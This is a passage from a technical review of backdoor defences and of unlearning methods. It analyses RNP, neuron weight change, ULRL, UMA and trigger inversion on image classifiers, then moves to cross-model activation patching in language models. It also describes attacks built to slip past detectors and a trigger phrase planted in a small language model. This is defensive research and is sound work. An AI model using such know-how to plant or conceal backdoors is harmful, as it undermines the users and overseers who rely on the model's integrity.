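Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, turned this idea into a procedure called RNP, which unlearns, recovers and then prunes. They begin with gradient ascent on 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 1% of the training set, allowing every weight in the network to change. They stop when accuracy on these pictures falls to 10%, which is chance for ten categories. This takes 5 to 15 passes through the data.

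For the recovery, they freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and give each filter a single number, its mask value, which multiplies all the weights in that filter. The mask values $m$ start at 1. Training on the same 500 pictures $D$ then adjusts them, within the range from 0 to 1, to lower the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log p_{m\odot\hat\theta}(y\mid x)\right]$$

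Here $n$ is the number of filters and $\odot$ means that each mask value scales its own filter. Finally, they return to the original backdoored network and zero out every filter whose mask value ended below a threshold. They raise the threshold until clean accuracy has dropped by about two percentage points. They call the pruned units neurons, although each is a whole filter.

The recovery has to make coarser changes than the unlearning, or it would reverse the unlearning. Suppose a filter has two weights, 0.8 and 0.2, and the ascent changes them to 0.2 and 0.6. If training could adjust each weight separately, it would tend to move them back, restoring the original network and its backdoor. A mask value multiplies both weights by the same number. A value of 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.3, and no value restores the original ratio of four to one. The network can regain accuracy only by changing how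 much each damaged filter contributes.

Li and colleagues explain that the network makes up for its lost features by drawing on the backdoor neurons, which end up with low mask values. The mask's upper limit of 1 suggests a simpler explanation: recovery can only turn filters down, so it turns down the ones that cause the most mistakes. After clean unlearning, the network mostly errs by assigning ordinary pictures to the attacker's target category. These errors correctly identified the target every time for each of ten attacks. Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for the smallest pattern able to send pictures to a given category, was right 15% of the time for one of these attacks and never for another. If the damaged network calls nearly everything an airplane, turning down the filters that favour "airplane" helps most. Some of these filters will carry the backdoor, but others may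 help to recognise real airplanes.

Li and colleagues also tested the steps separately on BadNets, a classic attack whose trigger is a small fixed pattern, much like the yellow square. Recovery without unlearning left the ASR at 100%. Unlearning and pruning without recovery brought it to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 40.5%. The full procedure gave an ASR of 0.20% and an accuracy of 92.22%. They then varied whether unlearning and recovery acted on single weights or whole filters. When both steps acted at the same level, the backdoor hardly changed. Unlearning whole filters and recovering single weights weakened it in the deep layers but not in the shallow ones. Only unlearning single weights and recovering whole filters erased it.

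Across 12 attacks on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, RNP lowered the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. The strongest earlier method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), perturbs neurons to do as much harm as possible and prunes the most sensitive ones. It left an average ASR of 14.25% and an accuracy of 90.64%. RNP had the lower ASR for nine of the 12 attacks. The gap was widest for an attack that makes the backdoor's internal features resemble ordinary ones, where ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP. ANP did better against an attack whose trigger varies from picture to picture, leaving an ASR of 9.20% compared with RNP's 15.24%. On larger photographs from 12 ImageNet categories, the average ASR over five attacks was 8.87% for RNP and 18.43% for ANP.

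### The 41 neurons of the BadNets backdoor

To reduce the BadNets ASR from 100% to 0.20%, RNP pruned 41 filters, fewer than 1% of the total. ANP pruned 94 and left 0.53%. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor. Their results at other thresholds make the number look less definite:

| Mask threshold | Filters pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
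| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Li and colleagues describe the mask values of backdoor filters as close to zero, but here none fell below 0.2 and only five fell below 0.5. The filters don't divide into two clear groups, so the number of backdoor filters depends on where the experimenter stops pruning. The results also don't show that each of the 41 pruned filters matters. Pruning 23 filters left most of the backdoor working and pruning 18 more removed nearly all of it, but pruning only those 18 might have had little effect.

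The backdoor's location is just as uncertain. In another test, Li and colleagues allowed masks in only one of the network's four blocks of layers at a time. They pruned between 55 and 67 filters each time, and the ASR fell below 10% whichever block they pruned. Clean accuracy was 93.61% after pruning in the last block and 73.37% after pruning in the first. If the trigger's signal passes through all four blocks, pruning can interrupt it in any of them, so lowering the ASR this way doesn't show where the network detects the trigger.

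RNP also works best when the trigger was common in training. These networks had learned from 5,000 poisoned pictures, a tenth of the training set. With 500 poisoned pictures, clean accuracy after RNP was 84.8%, and with 250 it was 56.32%. RNP would therefore struggle to isolate a backdoor like the yellow square, which was planted with a few hundred pictures. Using more clean data can also lower accuracy. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the unlearning set grew to 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that RNP had begun to prune ordinary neurons by accident.

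### Neuron Weight Change

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, left out the recovery step and measured directly how far clean unlearning moved each neuron. Their measure, Neuron Weight Change (NWC), adds up the absolute changes in a neuron's incoming weights:

$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\left|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\right|$$

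where $\theta_{k,i}$ is weight $i$ of neuron $k$ before unlearning and $\hat\theta_{k,i}$ is the same weight afterwards. If a neuron's weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 before unlearning and 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 afterwards, the changes are 0.4, 0 and 0.3, and the NWC is 0.7. The measure ignores direction. Had the weights moved to 0.9, −0.2 and −0.2 instead, the NWC would be the same, although the neuron would respond quite differently.

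Lin and colleagues had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could run clean and poison unlearning on the same network and compare the results. For each of four attacks, the neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer made of filters) that changed most in clean unlearning also tended to change most in poison unlearning. Clean pictures could therefore be enough to rank neurons by their role in the backdoor. But the correlation might also arise because some neurons change easily in any kind of training.

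A better check compares NWC with what the trigger does inside the network. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference that the trigger $t$ makes to a neuron's activation:

$$\text{TAC}_k=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_k(x\oplus t)-h_k(x)\right]$$

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so researchers can use it to check a method but not to find an unknown backdoor. Lin and colleagues selected the neurons ranked highest by NWC and counted how many also ranked highest by TAC. At every share of neurons they selected, the overlap with TAC was larger for NWC than for four alternatives, including the mask values of RNP and ANP.

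They built a two-stage defence on this ranking. After clean unlearning, they take the 15% of neurons with the highest NWC, find the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most, and set these weights to zero in the original network. For BadNets and three other attacks, this stage brought the ASR to zero and left clean accuracy between 81% and 83%. The second stage repairs the damage by fine-tuning (further training) on the clean pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning brought back some of the backdoor, up to an ASR of 7.6%. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones, so they added a penalty on the size of the gradient:

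$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\rVert$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the ASR stayed below 3% for all four attacks and accuracy returned to about 91%.

Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the two-stage defence left an average ASR of 2.18%, compared with 29.28% for RNP. Lin and colleagues gave RNP 0.5% of the training set as clean data, against 5% for their own method, because they found that RNP failed with more. When they limited their own method to 0.5%, its average ASR rose only to 2.93%, but its accuracy fell to 86.42%, below RNP's 88.99%.

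The defence's success at repairing a network is weak evidence that its ranking found the right neurons, because many different selections seem to work about equally well after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues varied the share of neurons selected from 1% to 90%, and for the two attacks they report in detail, the ASR stayed very low and accuracy stayed high over a wide range. The overlap with TAC is stronger evidence for the ranking, since it does not depend on the fine-tuning.

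### Unlearning and relearning the final layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, also run gradient ascent on clean pictures but examine only the final layer. On CIFAR-10 this layer has ten neurons, one per category, each with 512 incoming weights. Their method, ULRL (for "unlearn and relearn"), flags neurons whose weight changes are outliers under a median-based test. In their worked example, the trigger is a faint image blended into the whole picture and the target is category 0, "airplane". Neurons 0 and 6 scored 23.20 and 12.43, far above the cutoff of 3.5.

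They then give the flagged neurons new random weights and retrain the whole network on the clean pictures. An extra term in the loss pushes each flagged neuron's new weights $w_i$ away from the direction of its old weights $w_i^{\text{old}}$:

$$L_{\text{ULRL}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{old}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

where $S$ is the set of flagged neurons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, and it is lowest when they point in opposite directions. By the eighth pass through the data, the ASR in the example had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49%, with an accuracy of 90.43%. With 1% of the training data, the average ASR over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 1.23%. On another network, VGG19-BN, the average over ten attacks was 12.66%.

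Min and colleagues take the example as a sign that repairing two neurons can neutralise a backdoor. But the retraining changes every layer, so the two neurons may account for only part of the effect. The flag on neuron 0 is also unsurprising, because that neuron computes the score for "airplane". A network that has started to classify everything as an airplane has probably changed that score a great deal, regardless of which neurons detect the trigger. The flag on neuron 6, which computes the score for "frog", has no such simple explanation. So ULRL is better at identifying the target category than at locating the neurons that detect the trigger.

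### What clean unlearning moves

These accounts seem to contradict each other. According to Li and colleagues, clean unlearning mainly affects ordinary neurons and largely preserves the backdoor ones. But Lin and colleagues find that the neurons it changes most are backdoor-related, and Min and colleagues assume the same.

Activation data from Lin and colleagues resolve much of the conflict. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, neurons responded more strongly to triggered pictures than to ordinary ones. Poison unlearning lowered the responses to triggered pictures, whereas clean unlearning raised them. Both changed responses to ordinary pictures only slightly. So clean unlearning can greatly change a backdoor neuron's weights while making the neuron respond more strongly to the trigger. NWC is then large because it ignores the direction of the change, even though the network's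 behaviour shows an intact backdoor.

The mathematics of gradient ascent suggests why this happens. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for a wrong category $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the network gives to that category. For a picture whose true category is $y$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\left(-\log p_y\right)=p_k$$

so raising the loss pushes up each wrong score in proportion to its current probability. If a photograph of a dog has probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.06 for "airplane" and 0.04 for "cat", the push toward "airplane" is one and a half times as strong as the push toward "cat", and the difference tends to grow with each step. A backdoor is likely to give its target category a head start. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, calculated the smallest shift in the last internal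 state that would send every clean picture to a given category. For all six attacks they tried, on three datasets, the attacker's target needed the smallest shift. The easiest way to make a backdoored network fail on ordinary pictures may therefore be to strengthen the route to "airplane" that the backdoor already uses.

This also fits the simpler reading of RNP. If unlearning strengthens the backdoor's filters until they cause mistakes on ordinary images, recovery will weaken them. RNP can then find some of these filters even if their weights changed a lot.

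Li and colleagues also state that, without the recovery step, the neurons to prune are those that change least, because unlearning affects only the clean ones. The NWC results contradict this claim about weights. The supporting experiment is the one that removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 40.5%, so it damaged much more than the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They suggest that stronger responses to triggered pictures suppress the ordinary features and so reduce clean accuracy. But clean accuracy is measured on pictures without the trigger, and it fell to about 10% even though the responses to those pictures hardly changed. The mistakes must come from small changes in many neurons together, or from the final layer, where Min and colleagues found large changes. A neuron's activation can also rise without any change in its own weights, if earlier layers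 send it a stronger signal. The activation data make the reconciliation plausible, but they come from a single layer and do not show that the weight changes caused the stronger responses.

### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

RNP, the two-stage defence and ULRL date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on small image classifiers. Later results for RNP and the two-stage defence vary widely. Each entry in this table gives the average ASR, the clean accuracy and the share of the training data used for the defence, in that order. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 categories.

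| Test | RNP | Two-stage defence |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 5.03%, 92.18% (1% of data) | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8 attacks | 29.28%, 88.99% (0.5%) | 2.18%, 91.70% (5%) |
| Min and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 6.60%, 80.44% (1%) | Not tested |
| Iwahana and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 6 attacks | 62.65%, 93.56% (5%) | 47.38%, 79.76% (5%) |
| Iwahana and colleagues, GTSRB, 6 attacks | 14.45%, 87.60% (5%) | 74.99%, 93.18% (5%) |

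RNP's poor CIFAR-10 result in the 2025 re-test is partly due to the settings, since Lin and colleagues had already found that RNP fails with 5% of the data. That explanation doesn't apply to the two-stage defence, because 5% is its standard setting. Against BadNets, the two-stage defence left an ASR of 91.38% and an accuracy of 29.22%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 1.31% and 90.72% on a closely related network. Both methods seem to depend heavily on how the network was trained and how the backdoor was planted.

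Iwahana and colleagues blame imprecise location of the backdoor neurons, and say that methods based on clean unlearning still identify only a limited share of the neurons with high TAC. Their own method, which doesn't use unlearning, finds the class with an unusually small shift and trains the network to give the correct label even after the shift. This left an average ASR of 2.43% on CIFAR-10. But FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network without trying to locate backdoor neurons, left 2.02% in the same test. Evidently a backdoor can be removed without locating its neurons, so successful removal is weak evidence that a method has located them correctly.

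Clean accuracy is a weak safeguard as well. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that the average over all categories can hide large losses in a few. After ANP removed a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, overall accuracy was 1.91 points lower, but accuracy on the attacker's target category was 52 points lower. RNP sets its pruning threshold by overall accuracy. With ten equally common categories, its usual two-point drop could come entirely from a 20-point drop in one of them. If that category were "airplane", some of the pruned filters probably helped to recognise real airplanes. An analyst can check this by measuring accuracy for each category.

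There is little evidence that RNP works on larger networks of a different design. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) applied it to a transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection, to try to remove a watermark, a hidden signature that the network's owner had planted. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell to 0.08%, but 99.9% of the signature's bits were still readable, so RNP had not isolated the watermark.

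Another way to handle an unknown trigger is to reconstruct it and then unlearn the backdoor directly. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) does this for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and reports that knowledge of the trigger is separable from ordinary knowledge in the weights. UMA also looks for the trigger, but by unlearning a whole category.

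## Exposing a hidden trigger by unlearning a class

Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) used unlearning to look for an unknown trigger. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning makes a network forget every category to find the neurons behind a backdoor. Their method, Unlearning-based Model Ablation (UMA), makes it forget one category, such as "airplane", and then searches for a pattern that still makes the network output "airplane". Because the network can no longer recognise real airplanes, such a pattern probably doesn't rely on their ordinary features, so it may well be an attacker's trigger.

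### Trigger inversion and its false alarms

This search, called trigger inversion, is older than UMA. It reconstructs a trigger from a trained network and some clean pictures. Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known version, *Neural Cleanse*, in 2019. They reasoned that getting a network to label a picture of a dog "airplane" normally requires changing many pixels, but a backdoor creates a shortcut, so changing a small square is enough.

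For each category $k$, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that sends pictures from all other categories to $k$. It blends a pattern $t$ into a picture $x$ through a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 (keep the pixel) and 1 (replace it) for every pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

It then adjusts the mask and the pattern together:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p_\theta(k\mid x')\right]+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

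The first term is small when the pattern works. The second term is the sum of the mask values, which measures the pattern's size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this size penalty.

The result is one pattern per category. To check whether any pattern is suspiciously small, an anomaly index is calculated for each one by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of all these distances. If the median size is 99 pixels, the MAD is 6 and the "airplane" pattern covers 20 pixels, the index for "airplane" is 79/(1.4826 × 6), or about 8.9. Wang and colleagues flagged small patterns with an index above 2. All six of their backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks had an index below 2.

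However, the search for a trigger may find a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that nobody planted but that makes the network put most pictures in one category. Such a patch exploits the category's ordinary features, so a shape resembling a wing might make a clean network classify pictures as "airplane". *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes inversion as a choice between the class's features and the trigger's. In a small network for handwritten digits, inversion favored the trigger's features, but with traffic signs or larger datasets, strong class features might produce patches about as small as a trigger.

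Newer attacks also make the size of the recovered pattern an unreliable sign of a backdoor. Some use triggers that cover the whole image, which inversion can't easily reduce to a small patch. Others train the backdoored network to stay close to a clean one, which entangles the trigger's features with those of the target class.

### Forgetting one category

UMA tries to remove the source of the adversarial patches before the search begins. For each category $k$, it starts from a copy of the original network. The forget set $F_k$ contains clean pictures of category $k$, and the retain set $R_k$ contains clean pictures of the others. Write $z(x)$ for the original network's list of scores for a picture, also called logits, and $z_k(x)$ for the score of category $k$. The target for unlearning is the average score that category $k$ receives on pictures of other things:

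$$l_k=\mathbb{E}_{R_k}\left[z_k(x)\right]$$

With $z'$ and $p'$ for the scores and probabilities of the copy, training lowers

$$L_{\text{UMA}}=\sum_{F_k}\left|z'_k(x)-l_k\right|+\sum_{R_k}\left[-\log p'(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\sum_{R_k}\lVert z'(x)-z(x)\rVert$$

Suppose the "airplane" score averages 12 on airplanes and −2 on everything else. The first term lowers the score on airplanes to about −2, so an airplane scores no higher for "airplane" than a dog does. Gradient ascent would keep pushing the score down and might also destroy the connection between the yellow square and "airplane". The second term preserves correct answers on the other categories, and the third keeps all their scores near the original values. Because the third term sometimes stopped training from converging, Zhao and colleagues usually weakened it by setting $\beta$ to one divided by the number of categories.

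They also freeze the first 40 to 50% of the layers. Early layers mostly process edges and textures, which triggered and ordinary pictures share, and changing fewer weights should damage a backdoor less.

No term in this loss measures the backdoor, because the analyst has no pictures containing the trigger. Zhao and colleagues expect a backdoor to survive if the network changes little on the other categories. They don't report the attack success rate of the attackers' own triggers after unlearning, so the evidence for survival is indirect and comes from the search that follows, which usually detects the backdoor.

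### Searching the altered network

UMA applies the inversion formula to the altered copy, but with a penalty that adapts. If $\lambda$ is too high the search may find no working pattern, and if it is too low the pattern may be needlessly large. The best value differs between categories, especially after unlearning. At each step UMA measures $a$, the share of pictures that the previous pattern sends to category $k$, and sets

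$$\lambda_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{i-1}+\delta & \text{if } a>90\%\\ \lambda_{i-1}-\delta & \text{if } a<60\% \text{ and } \lambda_{i-1}>\delta\\ \lambda_{i-1}/10 & \text{if } a<60\% \text{ and } \lambda_{i-1}\le\delta\\ \lambda_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pattern that works almost always therefore has to shrink, while one that often fails may grow. With $\delta=0.02$, a penalty of 0.03 on a failing pattern drops to 0.01, and then to 0.001 because another subtraction would make it negative. (The paper's prose describes these adjustments the wrong way round.)

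Some adversarial patches survive the unlearning, partly because the frozen layers still compute ordinary features. To filter them out, Zhao and colleagues train a rough second network from random weights on clean pictures, in under 5% of the original training time, and try each recovered pattern on it. An adversarial patch is likely to work on this network too, because networks trained on the same task learn similar features, but only the attacked network has learned the trigger. UMA therefore discards any pattern that sends 30% or more of the pictures to category $k$ in the second network.

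The last step is a modified anomaly index. Since the patterns now differ in how often they work, each category gets a score that combines its pattern's success rate $s_k$ with its size:

$$d_k=\frac{100\,s_k}{\lVert m_k\rVert_1},\qquad \text{index}_k=\frac{\left|d_k-\text{median}(d)\right|}{\tfrac12\left(\text{MAD}(d)+\text{median}(d)\right)}$$

With a threshold of 2, a category is suspicious only if $d_k$ exceeds twice the median plus the MAD. If success rates are equal, its pattern must be less than half the usual size. The index can't flag an unusually large pattern, because $d_k$ is never negative and so can fall below the median by at most the median itself. UMA reports a backdoor if any category exceeds the threshold and its pattern does not transfer.

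### Tests on 1,700 networks

Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 1,000 networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers had made the backdoored half hard to distinguish from clean networks. The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs, or images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues trained another 700 themselves, 500 with one of five kinds of backdoor and 200 without.

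The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher anomaly index than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On the challenge networks, UMA averaged 91%, against 71.8% for Neural Cleanse and 50% for K-Arm, another inversion method. MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored networks from thousands of examples, scored 62.5%, but that figure comes from the competition's leaderboard and isn't directly comparable. UMA wrongly flagged about one in seven clean challenge networks as backdoored.

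On the other 700 networks, the average AUC was 91.2% for CIFAR-10 and 97% for traffic signs. The more informative results for an account of ablation come from removing UMA's own components. Zhao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, first without the transfer filter and then without the class unlearning as well:

| Trigger | Full method | Without the transfer filter | Without the filter or the unlearning |
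|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 91.7% | 88.8% | 68.8% |
| Composite (mixes ordinary features) | 83.2% | 89.0% | 50.3% |
| Reflection over the picture | 89.0% | 86.1% | 59.4% |
| Photo filter | 97.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Change to the picture's frequencies | 95.0% | 90.0% | 53.6% |
| Average AUC | 91.2% | 89.6% | 65.6% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of unlearning. It added 24 points on average, with the largest gains for composite and frequency triggers, where the search on the original network did little better than guessing. Unlearning did not help with photo filters, since the plain search already detected nearly all of them. The two-point loss there means little with only 50 backdoored networks per attack.

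Unlearning probably helps by making ordinary patches larger across all categories, so that a real trigger stands out where there is one. Without the filter or unlearning, the search missed 45.2% of backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 24% of clean ones. Unlearning cut the misses to 7.6% but left the false alarms at 24%. False alarms should have fallen if its main effect were to stop adversarial patches from looking like triggers in clean networks. The index compares categories within one network, so one category in a clean network may still stand out by chance.

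The transfer filter reduces false alarms to 6.4% but raises misses to 14.8%. Misses rise most for composite triggers, from 4% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the patterns recovered for the attacker's category contain ordinary features, so they transfer to the fresh network and UMA discards them.

Zhao and colleagues did not run the transfer filter without the unlearning, so the filter's value on its own is unknown. They also did not test whether the benefit depends on forgetting the right category. One could check by unlearning "dog" and then searching for an "airplane" trigger. If that helped as much, the gain would come from disturbing the network in general, and UMA's results would be weak evidence about the role of a category's features.

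### Later variations

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, combined inversion with the clean unlearning used in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. After that unlearning, the network's mistakes point to the attacker's target class, so they run Neural Cleanse for that class alone instead of for every class. On ten CIFAR-10 attacks, Neural Cleanse's detection score rose from between 10% and 90% to 100% for every attack. But a clean network's mistakes after unlearning may also concentrate in one class, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

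In federated learning, many participants train copies of a network and a server combines them. To find backdoored copies, Xu, Zhang and Hu unlearn each copy on clean inputs and look for those whose loss rises unusually far (*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, 2024).

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, pursued UMA's aim without unlearning anything. They leave the network intact and penalise the search for using the category's own features. For a picture $x'$ with a candidate pattern, the penalty is

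$$C_k(x')=\mathbb{E}_{F_k}\left[\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h(x'),\,v_k\odot h(x)\right)\right)\right]$$

where $h$ is an internal state and $v_k$ is a mask that selects the activations most useful for recognising category $k$. The penalty is high when the pattern makes a picture resemble real members of the category inside the network. Ten clean pictures per category are enough for this.

Adding the penalty to Neural Cleanse raised its average detection rate over eight CIFAR-10 attacks from 55% to 69%. The false alarm rate rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 28% to 30%, but fell from 38% to 26% on traffic signs. Since the method changes no weights, these gains support the idea that a category's ordinary features obscure the trigger, and show that unlearning is not the only way to deal with those features.

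Language models have an equivalent of the adversarial patch. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to judge film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously.", which made the model call negative reviews positive. They then ranked about 30,000 word fragments by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive". "Effective" came first, and "seriously", from the trigger, came 830th. When they applied a similar penalty to the features of positive reviews, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

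### What UMA assumes

The analyst must be able to read and change the weights, and needs a fair amount of clean data. Zhao and colleagues train the fresh network on the clean test set, which has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, whereas Reconstructive Neuron Pruning used 500.

UMA also assumes an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger works on pictures of every category. If the yellow square affected only dogs, it would fail most of the time in a search that also tried it on trucks and ships. In practice, triggers aimed at one category often affect others by accident, which helps the search. Yang and colleagues removed much of this side effect by adding training pictures that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. Neural Cleanse's detection rate for a small patch aimed at a single category then fell from 94% to 48%.

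The most important assumption is that the network keeps the trigger's features separate from those of the target category. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the average similarity, in a late layer, between triggered pictures and real members of the target category. For a BadNets patch it was 0.32, compared with 0.56 among the real members. For Bpp, an attack that slightly coarsens the picture's colours, the two values were 0.63 and 0.73. With Bpp, unlearning the category may well damage the backdoor too, so the search could miss it.

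An attacker who knew about UMA could try to create such an overlap on purpose. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, although composite triggers come close. Yang and colleagues tested their penalty against such an attack, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for "dog". Their best detector, which adds the penalty to a different search, still succeeded in at least 90% of trials. That result may not carry over to UMA, which changes the network itself.

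Running time grows with the number of categories, because each needs its own unlearning and its own search. The method took 195 seconds on a ten-category network, compared with 800 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At the same rate, a thousand categories would take more than five hours, and a larger network would take longer.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences, including UMA, in *SoK*. They did not rerun UMA, so the figures for it come only from its developers. They did rerun Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. All three usually caught BadNets but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, which poisons only pictures already in the target category. UMA's developers did not test it against Narcissus.

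### The recovered pattern and the real trigger

An analyst can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's actual trigger. In two face-recognition networks, Wang and colleagues recovered patterns that were in a different place from the real trigger and less than a sixth of its size. In one of them, the recovered pattern activated the same backdoor neurons as the real trigger, but less strongly. It raised their average activation from 2.1 to 8.1, while the real trigger raised it to 17.1.

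*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) points out that inversion methods assume a particular form of trigger and so do not generalise to other forms. UMA searches only for patterns blended in through a mask, yet it detects frequency triggers well. In those cases it presumably recovers a substitute trigger that exploits the same backdoor.

How closely a substitute must match the real trigger depends on its use. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that unlearning can bring the attack success rate below 30% even with random images in place of the trigger, if the analyst knows the target category. According to the same paper, when attackers hide the trigger among the features of ordinary images, imprecise inversion tends to recover those features instead of the trigger.

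*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a less favourable result for repair. The paper searches backdoored networks for alternative triggers, then trains the networks to answer correctly despite them. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 95% for three attacks and fell to near chance for a fourth. The paper's explanation is that a backdoor responds to a range of patterns, so suppressing one leaves others that work. Using a recovered pattern as the forget set may therefore remove only part of the backdoor.

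## Locating a fact by swapping parts between models

Unlike a backdoor, a fact in a language model has no trigger to search for, but researchers can often obtain a second model that lacks the fact. They can then move a part from one model into the other and see whether the receiving model gains or loses the answer. Depending on the part and the direction of the swap, the result may help show where the weights store the fact, where in the computation the answer becomes readable, or where an unlearning method changed the model.

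### Patching between two models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a separate internal state for each token through its layers. Each layer adds to these states in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each state separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's state to score every possible next token.

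Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two runs. In causal tracing, for example, a researcher gives the model "The Space Needle is located in", scrambles the states for "Space Needle", and then restores the original states one layer at a time to see which bring back "Seattle". Kim and colleagues point out that the model's later layers may also store the fact, so a restored state might contain only a hint from which those layers complete the answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) explains that if the state comes from a prompt about a different person, the differences between the two people add noise.

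Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between models given the same input. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. The model was right 66% of the time, while two versions trained further on arithmetic were right 82% of the time. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) from the arithmetic models into the original. Copying only the heads that fetch the object's name raised the original model's accuracy to the level of the other two.

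Swapping parts between the models could have failed, because further training could have changed how they encode information. Their common origin probably helped, since networks trained from different random starts, like the robot-control networks of Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, can end up with very different layouts.

Arithmetic training changes many things, however, so a successful swap does not show which change mattered. A better pair of models differs only in whether they know one set of facts. The TOFU benchmark makes this possible because its 200 authors are invented, so no model can have learned about them beforehand. The full model trains on all 4,000 questions and answers, and the reference model trains on all but the forget set. Both learn the format, the style of the answers and the facts about the remaining authors. If a state from the full model makes the reference model give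 a correct answer from the forget set, the reference model's weights can't have supplied that fact.

### The hijacking experiment

Kim and colleagues built such a pair from Llama-3.1-8B, leaving ten of the 200 authors out of the reference model's training. For each token in an answer, both models received the question and the correct tokens before it. The reference model predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, presumably because many tokens in an answer are ordinary words or repeat the question.

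Kim and colleagues then swapped in part of the full model, a method they call hijacking. They ran the reference model up to a chosen layer, replaced its state at the last token with the full model's state from the same layer, and let the reference model finish the calculation. Accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Only one list of numbers came from the full model, so it must have contained whatever the reference model was missing.

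The perfect score is less surprising if the swap can happen at any layer, because after the last layer the full model has done nearly all of its computation and the reference model only has to convert the state into output scores. The earliest layer at which the swap works is more informative.

Kim and colleagues use this to divide the calculation into two stages. In formation, the model computes the next token and encodes it in the state. In readout, the remaining layers turn that state into scores for the possible tokens. The reference model can perform the readout without having learned the facts, so they argue that unlearning should disrupt formation but not readout.

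Write $h_k(x)$ for the full model's state after layer $k$ on the text $x$, and $M^{\text{ref}}_{k+1:L}$ for everything the reference model does after that layer, where $L$ is the number of layers. The boundary between formation and readout is

$$\ell^\star(x)=\min\left\{\ell:\ \arg\max_v\left[M^{\text{ref}}_{k+1:L}\big(h_k(x)\big)\right]_v=t\ \text{ for every } k\ge\ell\right\}$$

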